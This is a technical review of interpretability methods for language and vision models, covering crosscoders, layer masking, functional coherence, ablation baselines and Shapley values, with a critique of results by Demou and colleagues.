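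The small constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, but it can distort the score. The published formula averages over all tokens, including those on which the latent is inactive. Removing a layer that was suppressing the latent can activate it on those tokens. An activation of 1 then counts as a relative change of 100 million, so one such token in 10 million adds 10 to that layer's average. Losing the whole activation on every token would add only 1. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent is active avoids this distortion.

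A latent that depends on two layers can score 2, but so can one with a dominant layer and seven others that each have a seventh of its effect. A high score can also mislead, because the formula averages over tokens before it compares layers. A latent that relies on only one layer for each token still scores 8 if it relies on each of the eight layers equally often. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a latent is active can change with the token, which suggests that such cases may occur.

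### Redundancy and joint necessity get the same score

Suppose three latents each have a total input of 8. The first gets all 8 from one layer. The second gets 1 from each of eight layers and has no threshold, so it loses an eighth of its activation whichever layer is removed. The third also gets 1 from each of eight layers, but it fires only if the total exceeds 7.5, so removing any layer reduces its activation to zero.

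| Latent | Loss when one layer goes missing | Sum of the eight losses | Functional coherence | Expected squared error under masking at $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer supplies 8 | 100% for that layer, 0% for the others | 1 | 1 | 3.20 |
| Eight layers supply 1 each, no threshold | 12.5% for every layer | 1 | 8 | 0.54 |
| Eight layers supply 1 each, threshold 7.5 | 100% for every layer | 8 | 8 | 21.5 |

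Functional coherence gives the redundant latent and the fragile one the same top score, because dividing by the largest effect discards the absolute size of the effects. Masking during training favours the redundant latent and heavily penalises the fragile one, so a high score in a masked crosscoder probably indicates redundancy. Without masking, there is no such reason to interpret a high score as redundancy rather than fragility.

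Reporting the sum of the losses next to the score would separate the two cases. If contributions add up and none is negative, the losses sum to 1. A larger sum shows that the latent needs several layers together. Many latents probably fall between these cases, because a negative encoder bias acts as a soft threshold. With a bias of $-4$, the eight inputs produce an activation of 4, and losing any layer removes a quarter of it. The losses sum to 2, while the score stays at 8.

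Contributions that cancel each other also raise the score. In the earlier example with inputs of $+20$ and $-12$, the activation is 8. Removing the positive input reduces it to zero, a change of 100%, and removing the negative input raises it to 20, a change of 150%. The score is 2.5 divided by 1.5, or about 1.7, even though the latent detects the work of a single layer.

### Leave-one-layer-out loss and Shapley values

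Researchers can directly measure the output quality of classifiers and image decoders. Let $v(S)$ be that quality when the classifier or decoder receives only the layers in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $L$ layers. The leave-one-layer-out loss of layer $\ell$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{\ell\})$. Du and colleagues measure quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the decoded image is closer to the original.

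The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Applied to layers, it is the average gain from adding layer $\ell$ when the layers arrive in random order:

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{\ell\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{\ell\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so they depend on what counts as the output with no layers. Du and colleagues use the image the decoder produces from an all-zero input as this baseline. They estimate the values by drawing random orderings of the 23 layers and adding them one at a time.

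Calculating exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) states that this takes $32 \times 2^{32}$ evaluations for a 32-layer language model. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore reports estimates. Both papers assign values to the network's own layers. A module that reads eight layers has only 256 subsets, so computing exact values is practical.

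A layer can have a high Shapley value and still be dispensable. Suppose that layers 1 and 2 both carry the same fine detail, which adds 6 decibels, and that layer 3 alone carries something that adds 1 decibel. In a random order, layer 1 is added before layer 2 half the time and is then credited with all 6 decibels, so layers 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 3, while layer 3 has a value of 1. But removing either layer 1 or layer 2 from the full set loses nothing, while removing layer 3 loses 1 decibel. Du and colleagues found this pattern after training on random subsets of layers. The shallowest layers still contributed most, but removing any one of them had little effect on the decoder.

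Shapley values alone do not separate redundancy from joint necessity either. If any one of eight layers is enough for a result worth 8, each layer has a value of 1. If the result requires all eight layers, each value is also 1. The leave-one-out loss for each layer is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the two measures are more informative together.

A leave-one-out loss of zero can mean that a part does nothing or that it is an unused backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measuring single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish the two. Their main example is from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which has a circuit that supplies the name of the person who receives something. The model's preference for the right name is originally 2.57, and deleting the three attention heads that normally write the name changes it by only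 0.28 because eight other heads take over. Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more damage removing each head does once the three main heads are gone. This method scored 0.94 at ranking the backups, compared with 0.60 for single deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Reading modules can also have backups. In the earlier example of renormalised softmax weights, every single-layer effect is zero, so a ratio like functional coherence becomes zero divided by zero. Removing layers in pairs takes 28 further passes for eight layers. If $\delta$ is the damage from a removal, the interaction between layers $j$ and $k$ is $\delta_{jk} - \delta_j - \delta_k$. A positive value means that the layers compensate for each other's removal.

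Interactions can involve many parts at once. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) disabled blocks in image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another way of moving information along a sequence. Disabling all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single-block effects, so scores built from single removals would have missed most of the damage.

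### What to put in place of a missing layer

Functional coherence is measured by replacing a missing layer's output with zeros, and a different replacement could change the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over a reference dataset and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it, substitutes the same component's activation on another input. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses gradient descent to find the constant that harms the model's performance least.

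Setting layers to zero and replacing them with their averages can give opposite functional coherence scores. Suppose that only layer 3 carries a rare feature. That layer contributes 10 to the latent on average and 18 when the feature is present. The other seven layers contribute a constant 10 each, and the encoder bias subtracts 80. When the feature is present, the activation is $18 + 70 - 80 = 8$. Setting any layer to zero removes at least 10 and silences the latent, so the score is 8. Replacing a layer with its average has an effect only at layer 3, so the score is 1, which is correct because only layer 3 carries the feature.

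Setting layers to zero can also make an evenly spread latent look local. Suppose each of eight layers adds 1 to the activation when the feature is present, layer 1 also contributes a constant $-50$, and the other seven together contribute a constant $+50$. Setting layer 1 to zero raises the activation from 8 to 57, a relative change of about 6.1, while setting any other layer to zero lowers it to 0. The score is about 2.1 with zeros and 8 with averages. Demou and colleagues used zeros when they found that standard crosscoders score about 2, so the measurement would be worth repeating with averages.

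How much this matters depends on how far a model's average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation of individual units in seven language models. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in the five models with averages close to zero, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero. Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on models from both the Gemma and GPT-2 families, but those crosscoders read whole residual-stream vectors, not single units.

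Other evidence on whether to replace components' outputs with zeros or averages is mixed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed groups of components from language models and reached the same conclusions with either method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros too aggressive, because a reduced model then had to keep more components to perform well. The paper attributes this to the fact that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike any they normally receive. However, in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, averages often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads.

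Resampling uses real activations, but it disturbs the input more than mean ablation does. If an activation has variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with its mean moves it by a root-mean-square distance of $\sigma$. The difference between two independent draws has variance $2\sigma^2$, so resampling moves it by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Kousar and Zia found that the two methods ranked the 12 blocks of their smallest network almost identically, but resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and less in none.

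Resampling also gives a reading module contradictory evidence. A latent for US states might receive seven layers from a sentence about Florida and one from a recipe, an unnatural combination even though each vector is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from one point with the other coordinate from another can produce a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Averages are therefore probably the best default for functional coherence, with zeros and resampled values as checks.

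### Masked modules practise the test

Measuring functional coherence involves setting a layer of the crosscoder's input to zero. A crosscoder trained with masking has received such inputs throughout training, but one trained without masking has not. Some of the difference between their scores may therefore come from training on zeroed layers, and not from a change in where the latents get their information.

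This matters little for a latent that only sums its inputs, because removing a layer removes exactly what that layer contributed. It matters more for latents that have thresholds or rely on constant contributions, and most for non-linear decoders. Du and colleagues show that a decoder trained only on the average of all 23 layers fails on the average of seven of them, although a decoder trained on those seven reconstructs images well. The seven layers contained the information, but the first decoder had not learned to use it in that form.

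The comparison is fair for a user who expects layers to fail, since that user wants the module to tolerate missing layers. Researchers could find out where the information lies by retraining the module without a given layer and comparing the losses, which takes one training run per layer.

### Copies of a feature and its use by the network

Neighbouring layers are so similar that a high score does not necessarily mean several layers built a feature together. Demou and colleagues cite earlier SAE analyses that found features with nearly identical directions across many consecutive layers. A latent that reads equally from eight such copies scores 8.

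To estimate how much of a score comes from copying, researchers could run a control experiment that gives a masked crosscoder eight slightly noisy copies of one layer's activations. In the linear model, the best contributions are then equal, so latents would score close to 8 without any computation across layers. Researchers would need to compare scores on real layers with that baseline. They could reduce the copying by having the crosscoder read what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the running total.

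None of these measures shows that the language model uses the feature, because the model has finished its computation before anyone removes a layer from the crosscoder's input. A latent could score 8 by tracking a property that is present in the residual stream at every layer but that no later component reads. To test for use, researchers have to change the model's own activations, for example by subtracting the latent's decoder vectors from the residual stream, and see whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues note that researchers often treat such interventions as the final test of whether SAE features are meaningful.

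Interventions on the model also need controls, because any disturbance of the same size might do as much damage. Kousar and Zia compared each mean ablation with a version that shuffled the same change across the activation's entries. In their smallest MambaVision network, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost as much. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the test can detect lost content when it matters.

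An intervention can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The share was at most 0.8% in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, two of the families that Demou and colleagues study, but about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, for one search method on a grammar task. The check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual, so the low figures do not rule the problem out.

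## Controlled experiments on crosscoders

According to Barez and colleagues, crosscoders should show which features persist through the residual stream and which ones later layers modify. This requires latents that follow a feature through several layers. In a paper published in May 2026, Demou and colleagues tested two changes meant to produce more such latents: factorisation, which ties together a latent's weights at different layers, and layer masking. Factorisation alone improves reconstruction and classification. Masking raises functional coherence, but only in factorised crosscoders, and it lowers classification accuracy.

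### Factorised weights

In a standard crosscoder, every latent has a separate encoder vector for each layer. Pythia-410M, a small research language model, has activation vectors with 1,024 entries, so a latent that reads eight layers has 8,192 encoder weights. Training adjusts each layer's vector independently, so training a latent to detect a feature at layer 9 does not help it detect the same feature at layer 10.

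Factorisation assembles the weights from shared building blocks. Let $E_{ji\ell}$ be the weight from entry $j$ of layer $\ell$'s activations to latent $i$. In the simpler of the two versions that Demou and colleagues tried, called CP (canonical polyadic),

$$E_{ji\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}.$$

Block $r$ combines a direction in the activations (column $r$ of $W$) with a strength at each layer (column $r$ of $V$), and $U_{ir}$ is the amount of that block in latent $i$. If a block is equally strong at all eight layers, any latent built from it reads the same direction at every layer. When training improves a block for one latent, it also changes every other latent that uses the block, at every layer where the block is active. The decoder has a separate factorisation of the same form.

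The main results use the other version, the tensor ring. Each weight is the trace of a product of three small matrices, one each for the activation entry, the latent and the layer. The tensor ring has three adjustable sizes, or ranks, where CP has one, so latents can differ more in how they spread over layers. Demou and colleagues think this is why it classifies better than CP on three of their four models.

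In the main comparison, the CP encoder is the same size as the standard one, although factorisation can also compress a model. On Pythia-410M, it has 7,707 blocks of 1,024 + 16,384 + 8 parameters each, or about 134 million in total. With 8,192 blocks, one for each pair of activation entry and layer, it could reproduce any standard encoder exactly. With 7,707, which is 94% of that number, it can still closely approximate most of them. Its advantage at full size therefore probably comes much more from how its weights change during training than from which functions it can represent.

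### The masking procedure

Layer masking changes only the encoder's input. A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 tokens with their activations $x_1, \dots, x_8$ at the eight layers.
2. For each token and each layer, draw $m_\ell = 0$ with probability $p$ and $m_\ell = 1$ otherwise.
3. Multiply each $x_\ell$ by its $m_\ell$, and let the encoder sum the contributions of the layers that remain.
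4. Apply the ReLU and BatchTopK with $K = 64$, which keeps 64 latents per token on average.
5. Reconstruct all eight layers from the resulting code and compare them with the original, unmasked activations.
6. Update the weights to reduce the error.

With $m \odot x$ for the masked input, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\ell=1}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell(m \odot x)\big\|^2 .$$

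At the default $p = 0.05$, the encoder loses 0.4 layers per token on average. After training, it always receives all eight.

### Design and main results

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers of each of four models: the third to tenth of 12 in GPT2-Small, the ninth to sixteenth of 24 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and the tenth to seventeenth of 26 in Gemma2-2B. Every crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used the same optimiser and learning rate. Each trained on 500 million tokens, or 300 million for GPT2-Small. They trained each variant once per model.

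The main comparison includes a per-layer SAE, a standard crosscoder, and factorised crosscoders with and without masking. If the SAE also keeps 64 latents per token, its task is easier, because it uses as many active latents to describe one layer as a crosscoder uses to describe eight.

Two of the measures, mean squared error (MSE) and cosine similarity, assess reconstruction. MSE depends on the size of the activations, while cosine similarity compares only their directions and is 1 when the directions match exactly. On Pythia-410M the standard crosscoder explains 98.6% of the variance but reaches a cosine similarity of only 0.870, probably because a few very large activations dominate the variance.

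The other two measures test whether a single latent can classify text. The six datasets cover professions in biographies, news topics, languages, programming languages, and the sentiment and product category of Amazon reviews. For each task, Demou and colleagues chose the latent that best separated the classes on training examples and tested it on new ones. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and here runs from 0 to 100. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the latent's activations on one class would have to shift to match its activations on the other.

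| Model | Variant | MSE | Cosine similarity | F1 | Wasserstein distance (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | SAE | 0.53 | 0.962 | 65.7 | 8.4 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.64 | 0.935 | 67.6 | 11.6 |
| | Factorised | 0.32 | 0.968 | 78.3 | 120.2 |
| | Factorised and masked | 0.33 | 0.967 | 73.5 | 68.4 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 0.03 | 0.936 | 65.0 | 0.5 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.05 | 0.870 | 47.4 | below 0.1 |
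| | Factorised | 0.03 | 0.928 | 74.3 | 10.2 |
| | Factorised and masked | 0.03 | 0.926 | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | SAE | 0.22 | 0.929 | 64.6 | 0.8 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 0.31 | 0.898 | 47.0 | 0.2 |
| | Factorised | 0.22 | 0.927 | 78.4 | 36.1 |
| | Factorised and masked | 0.23 | 0.925 | 71.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | SAE | 1.58 | 0.922 | 64.8 | 2.7 |
| | Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 0.874 | 51.2 | 0.2 |
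| | Factorised | 2.03 | 0.923 | 81.9 | 198.7 |
| | Factorised and masked | 2.07 | 0.922 | 73.0 | 39.1 |

### What factorisation contributes

Without masking, factorisation cuts the error by 29% to 50% and raises F1 by 11 to 31 points. On Gemma2-2B, the F1 of the best single latent rises from 36.6 to 93.3 for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and from 50.7 to 63.8 for news topics. The unmasked factorised crosscoder beats the SAE on 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The standard crosscoder has a lower average F1 than the SAE on the three larger models and a slightly higher one on GPT2-Small.

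None of this makes the latents depend on more layers. On Pythia-410M, average functional coherence is about 2 with or without factorisation. A crosscoder can therefore reconstruct eight layers accurately and classify text well while most of its latents get their information from one or two layers.

The size of the improvement also depends on how well the standard crosscoder was trained. Multiplying out the factors turns any factorised crosscoder into a standard one with the same outputs, so the standard version could in principle reach the same low error. It did not, which suggests a problem with training. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes training as quite sensitive for crosscoders that read several layers. Its crosscoder, which compares two models, used a learning rate of 0.00005, a sixth of the 0.0003 that Demou and colleagues used for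 every variant. A learning rate tuned for the standard crosscoder might close some of the gap.

The Wasserstein distances are harder to interpret because, unlike the F1 scores, they can depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling all the encoder's weights and biases and halving the decoder's weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged but doubles every latent's activation, and therefore the distance. Demou and colleagues do not constrain the length of the decoder vectors, so part of the thousandfold difference on Gemma2-2B could come from scale, unless they put the activations on a common scale before calculating the distances.

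### What masking adds

Demou and colleagues measured coherence on Pythia-410M for crosscoders with factorisation, masking, both or neither. Average functional coherence is about 4 with both and about 2 in the other three cases. Average norm coherence is above 7 in all four cases, so the lengths of the decoder vectors don't show this difference.

The result for the masked standard crosscoder also makes it less likely that masked crosscoders score higher only because they adapted to zeroed layers during training. If this adaptation alone raised the score, it should have done so in the standard crosscoder too. The increase in the factorised crosscoder therefore probably reflects a real change in where latents get their information, although adaptation to zeroed layers may still account for some of it.

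Masking worsens reconstruction slightly and classification more. F1 falls by 4.8 points on GPT2-Small, 6.2 on Pythia-410M, 7.2 on Pythia-1.4B and 8.9 on Gemma2-2B. With CP factorisation, the falls are between 4.6 and 13.6 points, and on the three larger models the masked crosscoder is only about one point above the SAE. With one run per variant, a one-point difference is too small to interpret. The fall in F1 is more convincing because it occurs on all four models with both kinds of factorisation.

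The study's abstract reports F1 gains of 10 to 30 points and a doubling of coherence, but no single crosscoder achieves both. The unmasked version achieves the full F1 gain, while the masked version doubles coherence and gains 6 to 24 F1 points over the standard crosscoder.

Demou and colleagues also varied the masking probability on Pythia-410M, testing 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. At full size, coherence rises steadily with the masking probability, from about 2 to about 4. The tensor ring's error increases by only about 5%, but F1 falls by up to 14 points across the two factorisations. Demou and colleagues recommend at most 0.02 for users who care most about classification, and 0.05 or more for those who want latents that span layers.

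An average of about 4 out of a possible 8 fits the linear model, in which spreading a signal from one layer to four removes most of the penalty and spreading it to eight removes little more. But individual latents vary widely. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma2-2B, some score 1.0 and others score 7.

When Demou and colleagues cut the factorised crosscoder to an eighth of its full parameter count, the error rose from about 0.032 to 0.045 with CP and to 0.083 with the tensor ring. Without masking, coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 at every size, so forcing latents to share fewer building blocks does not by itself make them read more layers.

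It is not clear why masking lowers F1. Demou and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty on features confined to one layer. If so, some of the best latents for classifying text depend on few layers, even though sentiment and profession are matters of meaning, not surface form. Alternatively, masking may make latents rely partly on noisier copies of a signal, which would reduce accuracy when all layers are present. Measuring the coherence of the latent chosen for each task, before and after masking, would help distinguish the two explanations.

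### Semantic and surface latents

Demou and colleagues also claim that latents with high functional coherence detect concepts, while those with low coherence detect superficial patterns. They list ten latents from the masked Gemma2-2B crosscoder. One scoring 7.1 fires on verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", and one scoring 6.7 fires on "vampire", "werewolf" and related words. Latents with a score of 1.0 include detectors for closing brackets and for characters in colour codes. These examples come from the two extremes, so they do not show how closely coherence and meaning are related in the rest of the dictionary.

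For a larger sample, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, score every latent from 0 to 1 for semantic patterns and separately for surface patterns. They gave the model the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and up to two short passages of context. They counted a latent as semantic if its semantic score was above 0.7 and its surface score was below 0.3, and as surface if the reverse held.

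| Model | Standard crosscoder: semantic | Standard crosscoder: surface | Factorised and masked: semantic | Factorised and masked: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma2-2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rises by a factor of 3 to 13. The comparison changes both factorisation and masking, so it cannot show how much of the rise comes from masking. Factorisation could account for all of it, because the unmasked factorised crosscoder has the best single latents for sentiment, profession and news topic. Running the same ratings on that crosscoder, which Demou and colleagues have already trained, would separate the two effects.

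The counts also suggest that the standard crosscoder used its dictionary poorly. On GPT2-Small and Pythia-410M, about 80% of its 16,384 latents fit neither category, compared with 51% and 37% in the factorised and masked version. Some of these latents may rarely or never fire. If so, part of the gain comes from making more latents active, which would also explain why the number of surface latents rises on three of the four models.

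The ratings are uncertain. Demou and colleagues warn that a cheap judge is not always reliable when words share both a grammatical role and a meaning. For example, "regret" and "despise" are both verbs and both express negative feelings.

### Why masking may need factorisation

Demou and colleagues attribute the interaction to the standard crosscoder's weights being independent across layers. They argue that masking only adjusts a latent's weights at layers it already uses and cannot extend the latent to new layers. Factorisation makes this possible because an update at one layer changes shared blocks that also act at other layers.

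This explanation seems incomplete. Latents in a standard crosscoder do not start out confined to one layer, because their initial weights are random and of similar size at all eight layers. Training also changes a latent's encoder weights at every unmasked layer whenever the latent fires. A more likely obstacle is the sparsifier, which usually turns off a latent when its main layer is masked and so blocks the gradient that would strengthen its weights at other layers. Shared blocks could avoid this, because training still updates them through other latents that remain active.

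Two further experiments could test the idea. One would pass gradients to latents that masking has silenced in a standard crosscoder. The other would initialise each latent with the same encoder vector at every layer and track when its coherence falls. If either change let masking work without factorisation, the independence of the weights would not be the main problem.

Another useful experiment would compare layer masking with masking the same share of individual activation entries. Mathematically, only removing whole layers should spread latents across layers, but in a non-linear crosscoder with shared blocks, ordinary noise might have some of the same effect.

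Demou and colleagues note that they have not tested the full depth of a network, other sparsifiers or much larger dictionaries, and that the best masking probability seems to depend on the model and data. Factorisation adds less than 10% to training time. As of October 2026, no independent replication appears to have been published.

### The sparsity rule and misleading decoder norms

The choice of sparsifier may explain why decoder norms are spread so evenly even in standard crosscoders. The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty that weights activations by decoder length. A latent with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at eight layers adds 8 to this penalty. Eight separate latents that each write to one layer also add 8 in total, so the penalty doesn't favour sharing a latent across layers. BatchTopK counts active latents, so one shared latent takes up one of the 64 places,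 while eight separate latents take up eight. This strongly favours latents that write to every layer, but doesn't restrict how many layers they read.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports this weakness of the L1 penalty in crosscoders that compare two models at one layer, here the middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and its chat-tuned version. Researchers had assumed that a latent represents something new in the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 such "chat-only" latents, but most were not specific to the chat model.

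Minder and colleagues identify two causes. In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty pushes a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the concept is present, more weakly, in the base model. In latent decoupling, the base model has the concept, but other latents reconstruct it there. To detect both, they measure what multiple of the latent's chat contribution best fits the base model's activations, and divide it by the corresponding figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Fitting the reconstruction error and the reconstruction separately shows which cause is responsible.

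With BatchTopK, both artefacts nearly disappeared, and decoder norms became a good guide to which latents matter for chat behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output was from normal chat output. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the latents with the most chat-specific decoder norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

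Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK throughout, so the L1 penalty did not cause the gap they found between norm coherence and functional coherence. The two studies show that decoder norms can make a shared concept look specific to one source under an L1 penalty, and can make a latent that reads only one layer look as if it spans eight in a BatchTopK crosscoder. The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues might get their information from either model. Zeroing one model's activations at a time would show which.

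### Whether the features persist across layers

High functional coherence is desirable only if the features extend across layers. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues gives some independent evidence of whether they do, because it shows which layers each latent is active in.

For each token, Lawson and colleagues calculate how a latent's activation is distributed over the layers and take the variance of the layer number. Zero variance means the latent is active at only one layer. Across language models with 70 million to about 3 billion parameters, the variance within single tokens is only about 1% to 10% of the same latent's variance when all tokens are pooled. The pooled variance of a typical latent is 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents and tokens.

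These figures rule out latents that switch on early and stay on to the end, but not latents that persist for a few layers. Suppose that, over many tokens, a latent is equally active at all layers of a 12-layer model, so its pooled variance is 11.9. If it is equally active at three neighbouring layers on any one token, the variance for that token is 0.67, about 6% of the pooled figure. Lawson and colleagues also make the stronger observation that most latents are active at only one layer for a given prompt, but they base it on plots for a single example sentence.

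Lawson and colleagues first tried joining all layers into one input, much as a crosscoder does, but gave it up. One reason was that a single code for all layers cannot show how features change from layer to layer. Another was that attention brings in information from other tokens, so a token's vector may represent the word itself in early layers and its context in later ones, and they doubt that one code should cover both. Demou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using eight neighbouring layers from the middle of each network, where the content changes less than over the full depth. A crosscoder for all 26 layers of Gemma2-2B might have fewer features that extend across its whole input, and masking could then do more harm.

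Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a crosscoder's latents match the features the network uses in its intermediate steps. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a related failure in cross-layer transcoders, which read one layer and predict the outputs of feed-forward networks at that layer and later ones. In one small model that solves a task in two steps, a transcoder can reproduce the output perfectly with features from only one layer, and so miss the second step. The post argues that the sparsity penalty encourages this, because leaving out the intermediate features reduces the number of active latents. Its evidence so far is a few case studies, but crosscoders also trade reconstruction against sparsity, so they may have a similar problem.

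### Removing other parts of the input

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one shared dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). In each training step they picked one model at random, encoded only its activations and reconstructed the activations of all three from the resulting code. This takes the removal of whole sources to its limit, but they did it for practical reasons. Encoding all three at once would have taken too much memory and computation, and training on random pairs converged slowly.

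This differs from layer masking at $p = 0.05$. A crosscoder sums its encoders' contributions, so eight layers can each supply an eighth of a latent's activation. A universal SAE uses only one encoder at a time, so each encoder must produce the whole activation from its own model. A latent can therefore reconstruct all three models well only if each model contains enough information to activate it.

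More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often for all three models. A latent could do this while firing on different images for each model, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often each latent fired for all three at once. For roughly the top 100 latents, this happened in 50% to 80% of the cases in which any one model activated them. The average over the top 1,000 was lower, at 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT.

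Some latents remained specific to one model despite this training. Several fire only for DinoV2, on lines that converge towards a vanishing point, on tilted views or on the corners of box-shaped objects. Removing sources at random does not eliminate every source-specific feature, at least when the dictionary has room for them, but it seems to change which features the dictionary contains. Between 23% and 38% of the latents closely matched one in an SAE trained on a single model, and Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that universal training selects features that all models represent well. They did not compare it with encoding all three models at once, so the effect of random selection is unknown, and different random seeds alone could account for some of the mismatch.

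Masking can also remove words before the language model processes them. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They wanted to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stop firing on short words because another latent already covers them.

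Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested SAEs with 4,096 latents on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With about 20 latents active per token, masking raised their absorption score, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma. The Gemma score fell from 99.0 to 97.3 with 80 active latents, and fell slightly with 160. Classification with a few latents improved in some settings and got slightly worse in others, so the claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

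They also trained classifiers on the SAE latents and tested them on eight datasets unlike the training data. With 20 active latents, masking improved the average result by 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Classifiers that used the language model's raw activations still did better. The improvement is evidence about generalisation to new data, which Demou and colleagues did not test. It is not evidence about dependence on a single layer, because each SAE takes input from only one layer.

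Token masking also lacks the penalty that layer masking imposes, because Narayanaswamy and colleagues train the SAE to reconstruct the activations of the altered text rather than the original, so it never has to restore missing information. The method works more like adding training data in which words occur together less predictably. Its modest gains are therefore not evidence that layer masking would make a crosscoder generalise better.

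## Controlled experiments on classifiers and decoders that read several layers

Researchers can check the outputs of classifiers and image decoders against a correct answer, so they can directly measure how much layer masking harms performance and how much it protects it. The fullest evidence comes from an image decoder that reads 23 layers. After training with heavy masking, it loses less than 0.5 decibels of image quality when any one layer is missing, compared with up to 3 decibels after standard training. It is less clear whether masking also improves newly generated images, partly because only the standard decoder was trained with added noise. Earlier work on language models used similar methods but did not isolate their effect.

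### Mixing the layers of BERT

ELMo, a language model that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2018, supplied other programs with a learned mix of its layers. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (Kondratyuk and Straka, 2019) used a similar mix and added layer masking. Its model, UDify, reads all 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model. For each word in a sentence, UDify predicts the part of speech, features such as number and tense, the dictionary form, and the word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. It does this in 75 languages.

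With $h_{ij}$ for BERT's vector at layer $i$ for word $j$, the classifiers receive

$$e_j = c\sum_{i=1}^{12} \text{softmax}(w)_i\, h_{ij}.$$

Training sets the scores $w_i$ and the scale $c$ separately for each of the four tasks, and a task's values are the same for every word. To stop the classifiers from overfitting to any single layer, Kondratyuk and Straka set each $w_i$ to minus infinity with probability 0.1 at each training step. The softmax then gives that layer no weight and divides its share among the others. At this rate, a step removes 1.2 of the 12 layers on average, and 28% of steps keep all of them.

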